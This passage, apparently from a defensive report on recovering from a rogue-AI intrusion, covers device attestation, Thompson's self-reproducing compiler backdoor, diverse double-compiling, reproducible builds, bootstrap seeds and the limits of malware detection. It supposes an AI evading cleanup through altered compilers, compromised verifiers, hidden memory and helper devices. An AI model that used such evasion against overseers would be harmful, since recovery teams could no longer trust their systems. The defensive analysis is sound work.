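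Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues (2009) broke several software-only attestation schemes on commercially available sensors. One attack compressed the genuine code, which freed space for malware but still let the device recover the original bytes for the checksum. Another built a rootkit from fragments of the genuine program, so the code memory contained nothing foreign. The instructions for linking the fragments were in data memory, which the scheme did not check. Perito was one of the attackers, and the proof of secure erasure followed a year later. Two of the designers of SWATT and Pioneer published a rebuttal, but *ESAU* (2026), a paper on checking connected devices, still describes software-only attestation as dependent on strong assumptions and strict timing.

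The time limit is another weakness. Processors do not always take the same time for the same task, so verifiers allowed some slack. *Establishing Software Root of Trust Unconditionally* (Gligor and Woo, 2019) reviewed systems that allowed between 0.2 and 2.6 percent. On one small board, Pioneer's checksum took about 750 seconds. Slack of 0.2 percent would be 1.5 seconds, enough for the board's processor to run hundreds of millions of extra instructions. Nobody had proved that the checksum programs were the fastest possible, either. An attacker who found a faster one could use the time saved to hide malware.

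### A task with no shortcut

Gligor and Woo set out to remove both weaknesses. Their method is meant to work "unconditionally", which means without secrets in the device, trusted hardware modules, or any assumed limit on the attacker's computing power. It still requires a trustworthy verifier, a source of true random numbers and a correct specification of the hardware.

Their test treats the contents of memory as the coefficients of a polynomial and asks for its value at a random point *x*, keeping only the remainder after division by a prime *p*. Take a memory of three words, 3, 5 and 2, with *x* = 4 and *p* = 11. The polynomial is 3*x*² + 5*x* + 2. Horner's rule evaluates it by repeatedly multiplying by *x* and adding the next word:

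- 3 × 4 + 5 = 17, which leaves remainder 6.
- 6 × 4 + 2 = 26, which leaves remainder 4.

The correct answer is 4. If malware has changed the 5 to a 6, the answer becomes 8. With such a small prime, altered memory would often give the right answer by chance, so the real test uses a prime close to 2^31 or 2^63, depending on the processor.

The full test also combines each memory word *v* with a number *s* that the device computes from *k* fresh random numbers:

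answer = (*v_d* ⊕ *s_d*)*x^d* + … + (*v*₁ ⊕ *s*₁)*x* + (*v*₀ ⊕ *s*₀) mod *p*

The symbol ⊕ means exclusive or, which combines two numbers bit by bit. The verifier chooses *k* so that the random numbers fill all the processor's general-purpose registers (the small stores it uses for calculation), which leaves malware no spare register to use.

Gligor and Woo prove that, except with probability at most 3/*p*, any program that produces the answer needs at least *k* + 22 words of working space and at least (6*k* − 4) × 6*d* steps. With 16 registers (*k* = 16), that is 38 words and 552 steps for each word of memory. Horner's rule meets both minimums exactly. If the proven minimums were lower than any real program could achieve, the verifier would have to either reject every honest device or allow extra space or time that malware could use.

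Even after a device gives the correct answer in the correct time, malware could regain control, for instance through a timer set to interrupt the processor just after the reply. The test program therefore starts by disabling such interrupts. Gligor and Woo show how to write the program so that skipping any of the disabling instructions changes the memory contents, and so almost certainly the answer.

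A computer with several controllers has to run the test on all of them at once. Otherwise, an unchecked network card could write malware into a part that had already passed, then erase the evidence before it was tested itself. A fast controller could also do some of a slow one's work, so Gligor and Woo lengthen the shorter tasks to make all the controllers finish almost together. For a system with 16 processor cores and controllers using 64-bit words, they put the chance of malware surviving one run below 2^−55.

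These figures apply to a mathematical model in which every instruction takes one unit of time. On real hardware, Gligor and Woo timed only the polynomial and did not build the complete protocol or test it against malware. On a Gumstix board with a 1-gigahertz ARM processor and 512 megabytes of memory, the calculation took about 700 seconds, slightly less time than Pioneer's checksum. Switching off the processor's caches, which hold recently used data for quick access, made the calculation 53 times slower, which shows how much the model's assumptions matter. A verifier that allowed for the uncached time would give malware that had secretly kept the caches on far more time than it needed.

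### TrustCheckpoints

Doku and Dinda built the first working version of this approach. They tested a RockPro64, a single-board computer with ARM processor cores. A Raspberry Pi Pico W, a cheap microcontroller board, timed it over a serial cable, and a second RockPro64 generated the random challenges.

The owner first takes a snapshot, called a checkpoint, of a device known to be clean. It covers the registers, the small, fast memory on the processor chip, and selected parts of main memory. The owner also records how long the test normally takes. A suspect device of the same model later restores the checkpoint and runs the test, which goes through all 192 kilobytes of its on-chip memory 500 times in random order. To stay in that memory, malware has to keep swapping places with the genuine contents, using slower memory elsewhere.

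The 500 passes compensate for variation in the serial link's timing, which is several microseconds and could hide the delay from one swap. To imitate the smallest possible malware, Doku and Dinda swapped a single word on each pass. They ran each scenario 50 times.

| Scenario | Average time | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Clean device | 9.590 seconds | – |
| One word swapped to main memory on each pass | 9.594 seconds | About 4 milliseconds |
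| One word swapped to faster input/output memory on each pass | 9.591 seconds | About 1 millisecond |

Clean runs typically differed from their average by about 0.2 milliseconds. Three statistical methods caught every simulated attack, and only one raised false alarms, on 9 percent of clean runs in the comparison with the harder attack. With only 50 runs per scenario, a method that caught every attack in the test could still miss up to about 6 percent of attacks. One of the methods flags the most extreme 5 percent of clean timings by design, so its reported false-alarm rate of zero is unlikely to hold in regular use.

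One pass over all 4 gigabytes of the board's memory took about 28 minutes. One extra access to the board's flash storage lengthened the average run by 3.6 seconds, but the difference from clean runs was significant in only one of two statistical tests. Doku and Dinda recommend testing the on-chip memory first, then using the code there to hash the main memory and clear the unused part.

The experiment shows that the timing signal exists on an ordinary board. It is weaker evidence that the test would catch a determined attacker, because the simulated malware only added work and did not look for a faster way to do the calculation. Doku and Dinda argue that their hand-written program wastes no cycles on this processor, but Gligor and Woo's proof applies to an abstract model of a computer, not to the chip itself. Heat is a more immediate problem because a hot processor can slow down by tens of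 milliseconds, far more than the delay from either attack. The board therefore needs steady cooling and a fixed clock speed.

### The assumptions against a capable AI

The verifier has to know the hardware exactly. An erasure proof mainly requires knowing the amount of memory, but a timing check also depends on the clock speed and how long each instruction takes. If malware could run the processor 1 percent faster than the verifier expected, it would gain almost 100 milliseconds in the TrustCheckpoints test. On some controllers, a technician can prevent this by supplying an external clock signal. The normal timing also has to come from a clean device, ideally one from a box sealed before the cut-off date, because an infected reference device would make the infected timing look normal.

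Undeclared memory threatens both methods. Manuals can omit test registers and buffers, and some makers sell chips with more memory than they advertise. An AI could have found such areas by experimenting on thousands of units. But it could not add memory remotely, so engineers who carefully examine a few units of a device model learn something about all the others. They would still miss a circuit hidden in the chip, and neither method works against altered hardware.

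The helper problem arises when another computer answers for the device. A compromised sensor could forward the random data to a nearby laptop, which has enough memory to store it and return the correct hash. Perito and Tsudik assume that the device communicates only with the verifier during the test. After a worldwide intrusion, any infected phone within radio range could be a helper.

This assumption is the easiest to secure physically. A technician can unplug every cable, remove any radio module, run the device from a battery and put it in a shielded metal box with only the verifier's cable going in. Perito and Tsudik also suggest jamming the device's radio. The verifier's cable has to lead straight to the chip under test, because a USB or network controller in between could itself be a helper. The technician also needs to disconnect other parts inside the same case or test them at the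 same time.

Even without a box, a strict time limit can exclude distant helpers. But Amodo Design's limit of one millisecond is long enough for a signal to travel about 100 kilometres through optical fibre and back, and a helper in the same data centre could reply within microseconds. The limit would therefore not make it safe to leave the network cables plugged in.

An honest verifier is harder to guarantee, since the verifier is also a computer. If the AI controlled it, the verifier could approve every device. More subtly, it could generate its "random" data from a 16-byte seed. Malware that had the seed could store only those 16 bytes, regenerate the data when needed, and use almost all the device's memory.

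According to an article in Research Features, Gligor argues that a simple external verifier is enough, and that people can establish that it is trustworthy without relying on other unverified components. Simplicity helps because an old microcontroller with a short program is much easier to examine than a laptop. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on verifying AI agreements between rival states, recommends cross-checking between devices that different parties trust and that come from separate supply chains.

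The same approach would suit a recovery team. Three verifiers of different makes could each supply a stream of random data, to be combined with XOR. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one stream is truly random and independent of the others. The machine that combines the streams could output false data, so each verifier should check the result. The exchange contains no lasting secrets, so all three can also recompute the expected answer from the record afterwards.

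### Where the method works today

The best candidates are small controllers with one processor, a fixed and well-documented memory, a start-up program in true read-only memory and a direct cable connection. Many sensors, thermostats and simple industrial controllers come close. For these, an erasure proof in a shielded box is better than a timing check because it takes minutes, needs no clean reference device and does not depend on small differences in speed. If the chip has a working hardware programming port, a technician may be able to rewrite it directly, so the proof is most useful where that port is locked or missing.

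A single-board computer such as the RockPro64 is a borderline case. A laboratory could test one with its peripherals disabled and at a controlled temperature, but the method is not ready for technicians to use on thousands of different boards.

Phones are poor candidates for this kind of proof because each contains a separate modem processor, flash storage with spare blocks and several radios, which the owner cannot easily disconnect or test one by one. PCs and servers have even more controllers, often without public specifications. Doku and Dinda add that ordinary PC processors can interrupt any program to run hidden firmware routines, which the owner can neither inspect nor reliably switch off. A team could remove some parts from a server and test them on a bench, but no one has yet demonstrated a proof that covers the whole machine.

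## Rebuilding software from source when the compiler is suspect

An erasure proof shows that a device has been wiped of all its software, including any malware, so its owner still needs to install an operating system and applications. After a worldwide intrusion, the vendors' ready-made copies may be suspect. If the software is open source, the owner can instead rebuild it from its source code, the human-readable text that programmers write.

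Building software from source takes a compiler, a program that translates source code into an executable, the numeric instructions a processor runs. The compiler is itself an executable that an earlier compiler built from source. Nearly all C compilers are written in C, so building one normally takes another. An AI that expected a clean-up could have altered one of these compilers so that it would insert the same alteration into the compilers it built.

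### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described this attack in a lecture in October 1983 (*Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, 2023). The published version, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), builds up the attack in three stages.

Ken Thompson's "Reflections on Trusting Trust" starts with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source. Such a program can contain any amount of extra material, which it copies too.

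The second stage shows how a compiler can contain something that its source does not. In C, the characters \n stand for a new line. Suppose a programmer wants to add \v for a vertical tab, character code 11. The existing compiler rejects \v, so the programmer writes the number 11 into the compiler's source and builds a new compiler. The new compiler accepts \v, so the programmer can replace the 11 in the source with \v. The number 11 no longer appears in the source, but each later compiler gets it from the compiler that built it.

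In the third stage, Thompson altered the C compiler to recognise the source of the Unix login program and produce a version that also accepted a password he had chosen. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have seen this, so he added a second alteration, which recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both alterations into the result. He built this compiler once, installed it, and deleted both alterations from the source.

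| Compiler in use | Source code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Altered | Clean login program | Login program that accepts Thompson's password |
| Altered | Clean compiler | Altered compiler |
| Altered | Any other program | Correct program |
| Clean | Clean compiler | Clean compiler |

Reading the compiler's source cannot reveal the attack, because the source is clean. Rebuilding the compiler from that source with the altered compiler doesn't remove the attack either.

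Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler's 2009 doctoral dissertation, says that nobody there detected it. *Trusting Trust*, a page of notes that cites online comments, reports instead that somebody noticed the compiler growing by one byte each time it compiled itself, and unknowingly removed the attack by rebuilding the compiler from assembly code. If so, the attack was removed because of a mistake in Thompson's code that a more careful attacker would have avoided.

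Wheeler explains why several remedies that seem obvious fall short. A modern compiler is far too large for people to compare its executable with its source by hand, and Thompson had also altered the disassembler, the tool that displays an executable's instructions. Compiling the source with a second compiler and comparing the two executables doesn't help directly, because even two uncompromised compilers almost always produce different instructions. Using interpreted languages still means relying on a compiler, because somebody had to compile the interpreter.

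### Diverse double-compiling

A second compiler helps if it is used for one extra round of compilation. Henry Spencer suggested this in an online post in 1998, and Wheeler worked out the method, named it and proved it correct under stated assumptions. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler was built from its own source by an earlier copy of itself. Here, A is the suspect executable, S is its source, and T is an independent compiler.

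1. The team has A compile S and checks that the result is identical to A. If it isn't, the team is missing some detail of how A was built, and the final comparison would fail too. An altered compiler can pass this check.
2. T compiles S. Call the result X.
3. X compiles S. Call the result Y.
4. The team compares Y with A, bit for bit.

X and A are different files because different compilers produced them. If A is a faithful translation of S, however, both should behave the same way, just as two translations of a program that adds 2 and 2 will both print 4. Step 1 showed that compiling S with A produces A, so compiling S with X, which produces Y, should give a file identical to A.

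If A contains Thompson's alterations and T does not, X comes out clean. Y is then clean too, and it differs from A.

A match proves that the executable corresponds to its source. It doesn't prove that the source is harmless, so people still have to read S, where an attacker may have disguised a malicious change as honest code. The proof also relies on four assumptions:

- T, the computer it runs on and the program that compares the files contain nothing that would affect this particular test. T may be slow or have bugs, and it may even contain malicious code that S does not trigger.
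- T handles every language feature that S uses in the way that S requires.
- The compiler described by S is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input.
- The team knows exactly how A was built. If a different compiler built A, the team needs the source of that compiler as well, and T compiles that source in step 2.

A mismatch shows only that at least one assumption failed or that A does not correspond to S. The cause may be an attack or something as trivial as a folder name stored in the executable.

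Wheeler also describes a "pop-up" attack, in which malicious code appears in only one version of the source. An attacker might add it to version 2 and delete it from version 3. If version 2 compiled version 3, the version 3 compiler is compromised although its source is clean. A reviewer who read only the source of versions 1 and 3 would find nothing. Wheeler's safest remedy is to double-compile every release before using it as a compiler.

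### Wheeler's experiments

Wheeler tested the method on four compilers.

| Suspect compiler | Independent compiler | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TinyCC 0.9.22, a small C compiler | GCC 3.4.3 | Identical, after Wheeler worked around two faults in TinyCC |
| An honest Lisp compiler | GNU Clisp | Identical |
| A deliberately malicious Lisp compiler | GNU Clisp | Different, exposing the attack |
| The C compiler of GCC 3.0.4 | Intel's C++ compiler 11.0 | Identical, after Wheeler corrected the build process |

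The most direct test of double-compiling used a malicious Lisp compiler that Wolfgang Goerigk had written for earlier research. The compiler could reproduce itself from clean source, so it passed the ordinary self-check. The list of differences produced by double-compiling contained code that looked for a login program, which no legitimate compiler would need.

The other two cases show how easily innocent faults cause a mismatch. TinyCC stored some numbers in 12 bytes but set only 10 of them, so the last two held whatever was already in memory. It also mishandled a number conversion, which made it choose longer forms of some instructions. GCC stored the name of its working folder in the executable. Its build scripts also copied one library from the first round into the second without recompiling it, although the documentation described a complete rebuild. Wheeler had to trace the effects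 of this copying back through a very large program.

These experiments show that the method works on a full-size compiler and can catch an attack of Thompson's kind, but they did not clear any compiler that people were using. Wheeler and a colleague first tried to check the GCC supplied with the Linux distribution Fedora, but Fedora had not recorded enough about how it was built, so Wheeler built a new copy for the test. In the TinyCC test, GCC had also built the first TinyCC in the series, so an attack hidden in GCC could have affected both sides of the comparison equally.

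### Reproducible builds

The same bit-for-bit comparison is useful for all other software. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, build environment and instructions gets an identical program. In the talk *reproduce.debian.net*, Levsen (2026), a developer of the Linux distribution Debian, names timestamps and folder names as the most common obstacles to reproducible builds.

Debian has come a long way. A public service rebuilds each package that Debian distributes and compares the result with the distributed file. Levsen gave these success rates in May 2026:

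| Part of Debian | Packages for 64-bit PCs | Packages for any processor |
|---|---|---|
| Trixie, the stable release | 95.6% | 91.7% |
| Forky, the release in preparation | 97.2% | 98.3% |
| Security updates for trixie | 82.7% | 82.9% |

The low figures for security updates come from a small set of source packages, of which 15 to 17 fail in each column. A year earlier, Debian's van Baal-Ilić had put the figure for trixie on 64-bit PCs at just over 95 percent.

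In May 2026 the release team also began blocking new packages that cannot be reproduced and existing packages that have stopped being reproducible, according to OSnews' *Debian embraces reproducible builds*. Levsen adds that older unreproducible packages may stay for now and that the team can grant exceptions. Five or six groups run their own rebuilding services for Debian, and he asks for more so that nobody has to rely on him alone.

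Other collections are further behind. The July 2026 report from Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates this work, summarises a study of 12,180 popular releases from the main collection of Python packages. Two automatic rebuilding tools produced files identical to the published ones in only 15.4 and 19.1 percent of rebuilds. The researchers also wrote a program that ignores differences they consider harmless, and it accepted 60.2 and 78.9 percent of the rebuilds that started from equivalent source. After an attack, a recovery team would have to decide whether it agreed that those differences were harmless.

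Reproducibility can also be lost over time. The same report describes an attempt to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the app collection F-Droid had once reproduced exactly. The rebuild succeeded for 83 percent of them, and 94 percent of those were identical, so about 78 percent could still be reproduced. Missing dependencies, the other software that a build needs, caused 76 percent of the failed rebuilds, so an archive that holds only an app's own source may not be enough to rebuild it.

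Reproducible builds expose tampering with a single build server, because other people's results will differ, but they don't expose Thompson's attack if everyone uses the same altered compiler. Debian's rebuilding services recreate the original build environment, including the compiler, so a 97 percent success rate is no evidence that the compiler is clean.

Reproducible builds become much more useful once a recovery team has a compiler it trusts. If the team rebuilds Debian's own compiler and packages from source and gets the same files as those on an existing Debian disc, that disc is as trustworthy as the team's rebuild. Other people can then install from copies of the disc without compiling anything.

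### From a few hundred bytes to Linux

A team can build a compiler, and then all its other software, from a bootstrap seed of a few hundred bytes instead of checking an existing compiler. Linux distributions normally start from a much larger set of ready-made executables. The manual of Guix, a Linux distribution that builds its packages from source, puts their combined size at about 250 megabytes, which nobody could realistically inspect.

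In 2023 the Guix project announced in *The Full-Source Bootstrap* that it had traced more than 22,000 packages back to a seed of 357 bytes. The seed, a program called hex0, reads pairs of hexadecimal digits, ignores comments, and writes the corresponding bytes. For example, one line of its own source contains the digits 58 followed by a comment, and hex0 turns this into a single byte that tells an x86 processor to fetch a value from the stack, a part of memory.

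Each program in the chain is just capable enough to build the next:

| Stage | What it does |
|---|---|
| hex0 | Converts hexadecimal digits to bytes |
| hex1 and hex2 | Do the same, and also calculate the addresses that instructions refer to |
| M0 | Lets programmers write instructions as words instead of numbers |
| cc_x86 | Compiles a primitive form of C |
| M2-Planet | Compiles a larger part of C, and has source code in C |
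| GNU Mes | Runs programs in the language Scheme, including a better C compiler |
| TinyCC | Compiles nearly all of C |
| GCC 2.95.3, then 4.9.4 | Compiles large programs and, in later versions, newer releases of GCC |

GNU Mes has about 5,000 lines of simple C, so one person could read all of it. The source of GCC is far larger. The chain has to pass through old versions of GCC because every version since 4.8, released in 2013, needs a C++ compiler to build. The standard C library on most Linux systems has also needed Python to build since 2018.

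The size of the seed depends on the version and on what people count. *stage0-posix*, the collection that contains the early stages, lists it as 256 bytes. The chain can also use a second seed, a small program that runs a list of commands. *obuild*, a shortened version of the chain, lists this second seed as 640 bytes. Together, the two seeds total about a kilobyte.

Guix also depended on more than the 357-byte seed. To run the first steps, it used a ready-made executable of about 25 megabytes, roughly 73,000 times the size of the seed, and it needed a working Linux kernel.

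The live-bootstrap project can start with builder-hex0, a minimal kernel written in hexadecimal digits, according to Ecosyste.ms' *live-bootstrap*, a 2024 copy of the project's instructions. This kernel runs the early stages, then a larger kernel called Fiwix takes over, and finally Linux. The project also rejects source packages' ready-made build scripts and other program-generated files, because people seldom read them and an attacker could hide code in them.

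The chain has become much faster. Obuild builds GCC 4.0.4 from its seed in about 30 minutes on an Intel Core i7. In June 2026 a programmer announced shpack on Guix's IRC channel (*IRC channel logs*, 2026). It builds GCC 4.7, with C and C++, from the seeds in two and a half minutes. It works directly on 64-bit x86 and ARM processors, whereas the 2023 Guix chain began with 32-bit x86 code.

Shpack saves some of this time by replacing GNU Mes with a different early compiler and including a few generated files that live-bootstrap would reject. It also needs a running Linux kernel. One participant in the discussion objected that only the 32-bit x86 version of live-bootstrap could run without one. Another proposed, as a compromise, that somebody run the slow chain with its own kernel and publish hashes of the results. If the fast chain gives the same hashes, its users know that their Linux kernel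 did not interfere.

### The chain in a recovery team's hands

Nobody has used this chain to recover from a real attack. A team that wanted to do so could proceed roughly as follows.

1. *Prepare a computer.* The team chooses a PC that can run 32-bit x86 code, rewrites its firmware from outside, and removes its disks and network hardware. The live-bootstrap instructions call for at least 4 gigabytes of memory in an emulator, which is more than most PCs had before the mid-2000s.
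2. *Type in the seed.* Two people separately copy it from a printed listing that explains every instruction. A seed of 357 bytes is 714 hexadecimal digits, or about 12 minutes' work at one digit a second. If each person mistypes one digit in 300, each copy will contain two or three errors. The chance that both people make the same error in the same place is only about 1 in 1,900, so comparing the copies will almost certainly reveal the mistakes.
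3. *Test the seed on itself.* Given its own listing as input, hex0 should produce an exact copy of itself. The result is short enough to compare with the printed page by eye.
4. *Build the early stages.* Team members read the source of each program before they run it. The early stages include tools for computing hashes, so from here on the team can check each source archive against a printed list of hashes from before the cut-off date.
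5. *Build the compilers and the kernel.* This part runs unattended. The team records hashes of the main results.
6. *Repeat the work elsewhere.* A second team follows the same steps on a computer of a different make, and the two teams compare hashes.
7. *Check existing software.* The teams use their new compiler to rebuild a widely used distribution and compare the result with old installation discs.

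The second step is difficult because a PC without an operating system cannot accept typed digits and save them to a disk, so some other device has to write the first disk. The live-bootstrap instructions describe this need for outside preparation as an unsolved problem. A team can reduce the risk by writing the disk with a very simple device and then reading it back on two unrelated computers. The disk also has to hold the source files for the early stages. The readback has to cover these too, because they might differ slightly from the versions people can read on paper.

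*Verifying and documenting live-bootstrap* describes every source file and process in the x86 chain up to the first TinyCC, so reviewers can trace each program back to the seed.

### How independent are the builders?

Comparing results from several builders works because an attacker has to compromise all of them, and in the same way, to avoid a visible difference. Suppose there are four builders and each has a 0.1 chance of being compromised. If these chances are independent, the chance that all four are compromised is:

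0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

The chance that at least one of the four is compromised is much higher, at 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent, so the teams should expect some disagreements. A disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which builder is uncompromised, and three builders that agree may share a fault that the fourth lacks.

The calculation fails if one AI attacked all four builders. Suppose that half of each builder's 0.1 risk comes from a single event, such as the AI taking over a service that all of them use. The chance that all four are compromised is then about 0.05, or 500 times the calculated value. Adding more builders of the same kind cannot bring it below 0.05.

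There is some evidence that supposedly independent programs fail together even without an attacker. Wheeler discusses a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programs written by different programmers to the same specification failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. He argues that this matters little for double-compiling because two compilers are extremely unlikely to acquire the same malicious code by accident. That is a good answer about accidents, but a rogue AI could deliberately insert the same code into both compilers.

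He argues that defenders have the advantage over a deliberate attacker because they can choose any compiler for the test, or write a new one and keep it secret, while the attacker has to prepare for every possible choice. To hide an attack on 20 compilers, the attacker would have to make each one recognise the source of all 20 and produce matching results across all 400 combinations. A capable AI might manage that for well-known compilers. It would have much more trouble with a compiler that somebody wrote on an offline computer after the AI was switched off, because the code it left behind would have to recognise a program that did not exist when that code was written.

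The best reply to the common-cause objection is to include builders that the AI could not have reached:

- *Old computers and compilers.* As Wheeler points out, an old compiler is unlikely to contain code aimed at a compiler that nobody had yet written. This only counts if the team can show that its copy really is old, which is why he prefers protected original media. A computer that has been in storage since before the cut-off date offers the same protection for the hardware.
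- *Different designs.* Malicious instructions for an x86 processor do not run on an ARM processor. An attacker could write both versions, so a different design helps less than an early date.
- *Earlier results.* If somebody printed the hash of a reproducible build before the incident, the AI could not have affected that builder at all. A match with the printed hash is worth more than agreement among a dozen computers that were online during the attack.

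One such builder lowers the risk considerably. Suppose that three of the builders still have the 0.05 shared risk, while the fourth is an old offline computer with an independent 0.01 chance that somebody tampered with it. The chance that all four are compromised falls to about 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. These probabilities are invented, and nobody could measure the real ones after an incident, but the example shows why a recovery team should look for one builder with a different history before adding more similar ones.

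Old compilers, however, may be unable to compile newer source. Intel's compiler rejected three later versions of GCC that Wheeler tried. Newer compilers can also fail on older source, as when Fedora's GCC 4.3 could not compile GCC 3.1.1. The bootstrap chain avoids much of this trouble because its developers have already found a series of versions, each of which can build the next.

### The machine, the kernel and the firmware

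Rebuilding from source requires trusting the computer that runs the build. Its processor could execute instructions incorrectly, and its firmware could change the compiler in memory. *Stage0-posix* describes the bootstrap problem as solved "up to the firmware level" and invites hardware developers to take it further.

Any chain that begins under an existing kernel also depends on that kernel being trustworthy. Wheeler notes that an altered system, like an altered disk controller, could show examiners a clean compiler but run a different one. Starting from builder-hex0 avoids the existing kernel, but only on 32-bit x86.

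Some firmware is open source, so a team can rebuild it like any other program. *Practicalities* (anton, 2024), a comment on the news site LWN, suggests using coreboot, an open replacement for a PC's main firmware, either to start the bootstrap chain or as one of its products. Coreboot runs only on certain computers, and on many recent Intel models it still includes parts that Intel supplies only as executables. A team can't rebuild these parts because it doesn't have their source, and the same is true of the firmware in most wireless cards, graphics chips and disks.

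Only the owner of proprietary software, such as Windows or a hospital's commercial record system, can rebuild it from source. Wheeler suggests that organisations with access to private source code could double-compile it and publish hashes, so that customers could at least check that they had the same executable.

### Where to find unaltered source

All the builders use the same source code, so adding more builders doesn't protect against altered source. If the AI had changed GCC's source before anyone downloaded it, four honest teams would produce the same compromised compiler. The source therefore needs separate evidence of its age and origin.

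A program's published source package may also differ from the public record of its development. The July 2026 report from Reproducible Builds describes an attempt to match 2,984 Python packages to exact points in their development histories. Version labels worked for about 85 percent. Checking the rest would have meant reviewing more than 10 million recorded changes. Matching files by content reduced that number to under 65,000, which is still a lot of work for a recovery team.

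Software Heritage, a non-profit archive that the French research institute Inria launched in 2016, is the largest collection of public source code. It holds billions of files, including many from projects whose original websites have closed. Software Heritage computes an identifier for each file and folder from its contents, and a folder's identifier depends on everything inside it. A single identifier printed before the cut-off date can therefore authenticate a copy of a whole project, even one from a suspect server.

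The archive is online, so an AI might have altered or deleted its contents. The printed identifier would reveal an alteration but could not restore a lost file, so separate copies are important. The identifiers also use an ageing hash function, SHA-1, for which researchers have been able to create two different files with the same hash since 2017. An attacker who prepared both files in advance could exploit this, but nobody has shown how to make a new file that matches an existing one the attacker did not create. Wheeler recommends recording hashes from several functions, in case one of them fails.

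GitHub's Arctic Code Vault is much harder for an AI to reach. In February 2020 GitHub, the largest site for sharing source code, took a snapshot of its active public projects. It put about 21 terabytes on 186 reels of photographic film, and that July it stored the reels in a disused coal mine in Svalbard, Norway. Software cannot rewrite the film, and the snapshot predates almost any cut-off a recovery team might choose.

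The vault is less suitable as a working source library. Someone has to travel to Svalbard, scan the film and decode it on a clean computer. The snapshot also generally contains only the latest version of each project as of 2020, but the bootstrap chain needs specific old releases such as GCC 2.95.3, from 2001. Pressed source discs from Linux distributions of that period are a better place to look for them.

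The least expensive precaution is to store the source packages and their hashes before an incident. The complete chain uses a few hundred packages at most, so their hashes would fit on several printed pages. Libraries and universities could keep those pages with a set of discs containing the packages, all their dependencies, the build instructions and the hashes of the finished programs.

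## What can and cannot be proved about a software stack

A team that has rebuilt an operating system from source and found it identical to the copy on an old disc knows exactly which software it has, but not whether that software is harmless or works properly. People often call software "clean" or "verified" without saying which of four claims they mean. The table lists the claims from weakest to strongest.

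| Claim | Evidence it needs | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A scan found no known malware | A scanner on a clean machine and a list of known malware | New malware, or old malware in an altered form |
| The software equals a reference copy | A bit-for-bit comparison, and evidence of the copy's age and origin | Anything already wrong with the reference copy |
| The software contains nothing malicious | A definition of "malicious" and an examination of all the code | Honest bugs, and tricks that the examiners missed |
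| The software does exactly what its specification says | A specification, a proof and an accurate model of the hardware | Anything the specification omits |

The order in the table is approximate. Software that meets its specification is harmless only if the specification rules out every kind of harm. A match with a reference copy can also deserve a higher place if somebody has proved the reference copy correct, because the proof applies to every identical copy.

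### Why no program can detect every virus

Cohen (1984) showed that no program can reliably determine, for all software, whether it contains anything malicious. His proof concerned viruses, which he defined as programs that infect other programs by inserting a version of themselves.

Suppose somebody has written a perfect detector, D. It examines any program, always finishes, and correctly answers "virus" or "not a virus". A programmer can then write a program, CV, that contains a copy of D:

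1. CV runs D on CV's own code.
2. If D answers "virus", CV does nothing.
3. If D answers "not a virus", CV infects another program.

Suppose a detector D classifies every program as a virus or not a virus, and a program CV runs D on itself and infects another program only if D classifies CV as not a virus. If D classifies CV as a virus, D is wrong because CV never infects anything, and if D classifies CV as not a virus, D is wrong because CV infects a program. A perfect virus detector therefore cannot exist.

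Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, reaches the same result from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. Take any program P and add an instruction at the end to infect a file. The combined program infects the file only if P stops, so a perfect virus detector would also reveal whether P stops. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can answer that question for every P. (P might itself be a virus, so Evans first diverts everything it writes to a temporary copy of the files.)

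Under Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, no algorithm can decide, for all programs, whether a program has a given behavioural property that some programs have and others lack (Böhme, 2024, *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*). This applies not only to viruses but also to properties such as sending passwords to a stranger or obeying a rogue AI.

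These theorems rule out a method that is right about every program, but they don't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is harmless. A recovery team can reject every program that lacks such a proof. It will turn away some harmless software, but it never has to judge a program like CV.

Comparison with a reference copy avoids the problem, because comparing two files byte by byte always finishes and requires no judgement about what they do. The files must be identical, because Cohen also showed that no program can always tell whether two different programs behave alike. A tool that dismisses "harmless" differences between two builds will therefore sometimes be wrong or unable to answer. Cohen mentions another way to remove a virus without detecting it, which is to delete every file written after the virus first appeared. Accepting only installation discs made before a cut-off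 date works on the same principle.

In theory, it is possible to determine whether a program on a real computer will ever stop, because the computer's memory is finite. Evans notes that somebody could run the program until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state, which would show that it was in an endless loop. But even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, or about 10^2466, so nobody could wait for the result.

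"Malicious" is also hard to define. Under Cohen's definition, a compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus. Evans gives the example of a program that replaces the advertisements on web pages, which might be malware or an ad blocker that the owner chose to install. Somebody therefore has to write a specification, which states precisely what the software may and may not do.

### Who checks the checker?

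Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input. The proofs are usually too long for people to check, so a program called a proof assistant checks them. Rocq (formerly Coq), Lean and Isabelle are widely used examples.

A proof assistant is also software. A compiler built it, and it runs on an operating system and a processor, any of which could be faulty or compromised. Böhme calls this an infinite regress of trust, and notes that an attacker can target whatever people have decided to trust. Trusted components can also contain honest mistakes. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a programmer's tests of a version of the compression library zlib that had a correctness proof in Lean. The tests revealed a buffer overflow, a bug that lets a program write outside its allotted memory.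 The bug was in Lean's runtime, the code that supports the verified program, and the proof did not cover the runtime.

The usual reply is to make the trusted part small. A proof assistant may include many tools for finding proofs, but a small core checks every step against fixed rules. Bugs in the other tools may make them miss a proof or produce one that the core rejects. The core typically has thousands of lines of code rather than millions, so people can read it, and others can write a second one to compare it with. Programmers have written several independent checkers for Lean.

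Even with a checked proof, the team still has to trust the proof checker, the computer it runs on and the statement of the theorem. Using a proof checker is the same strategy as starting from a bootstrap seed of a few hundred bytes, and the two work well together. A team could build two checkers from source and run them on two unrelated old computers.

### seL4, CompCert and CakeML

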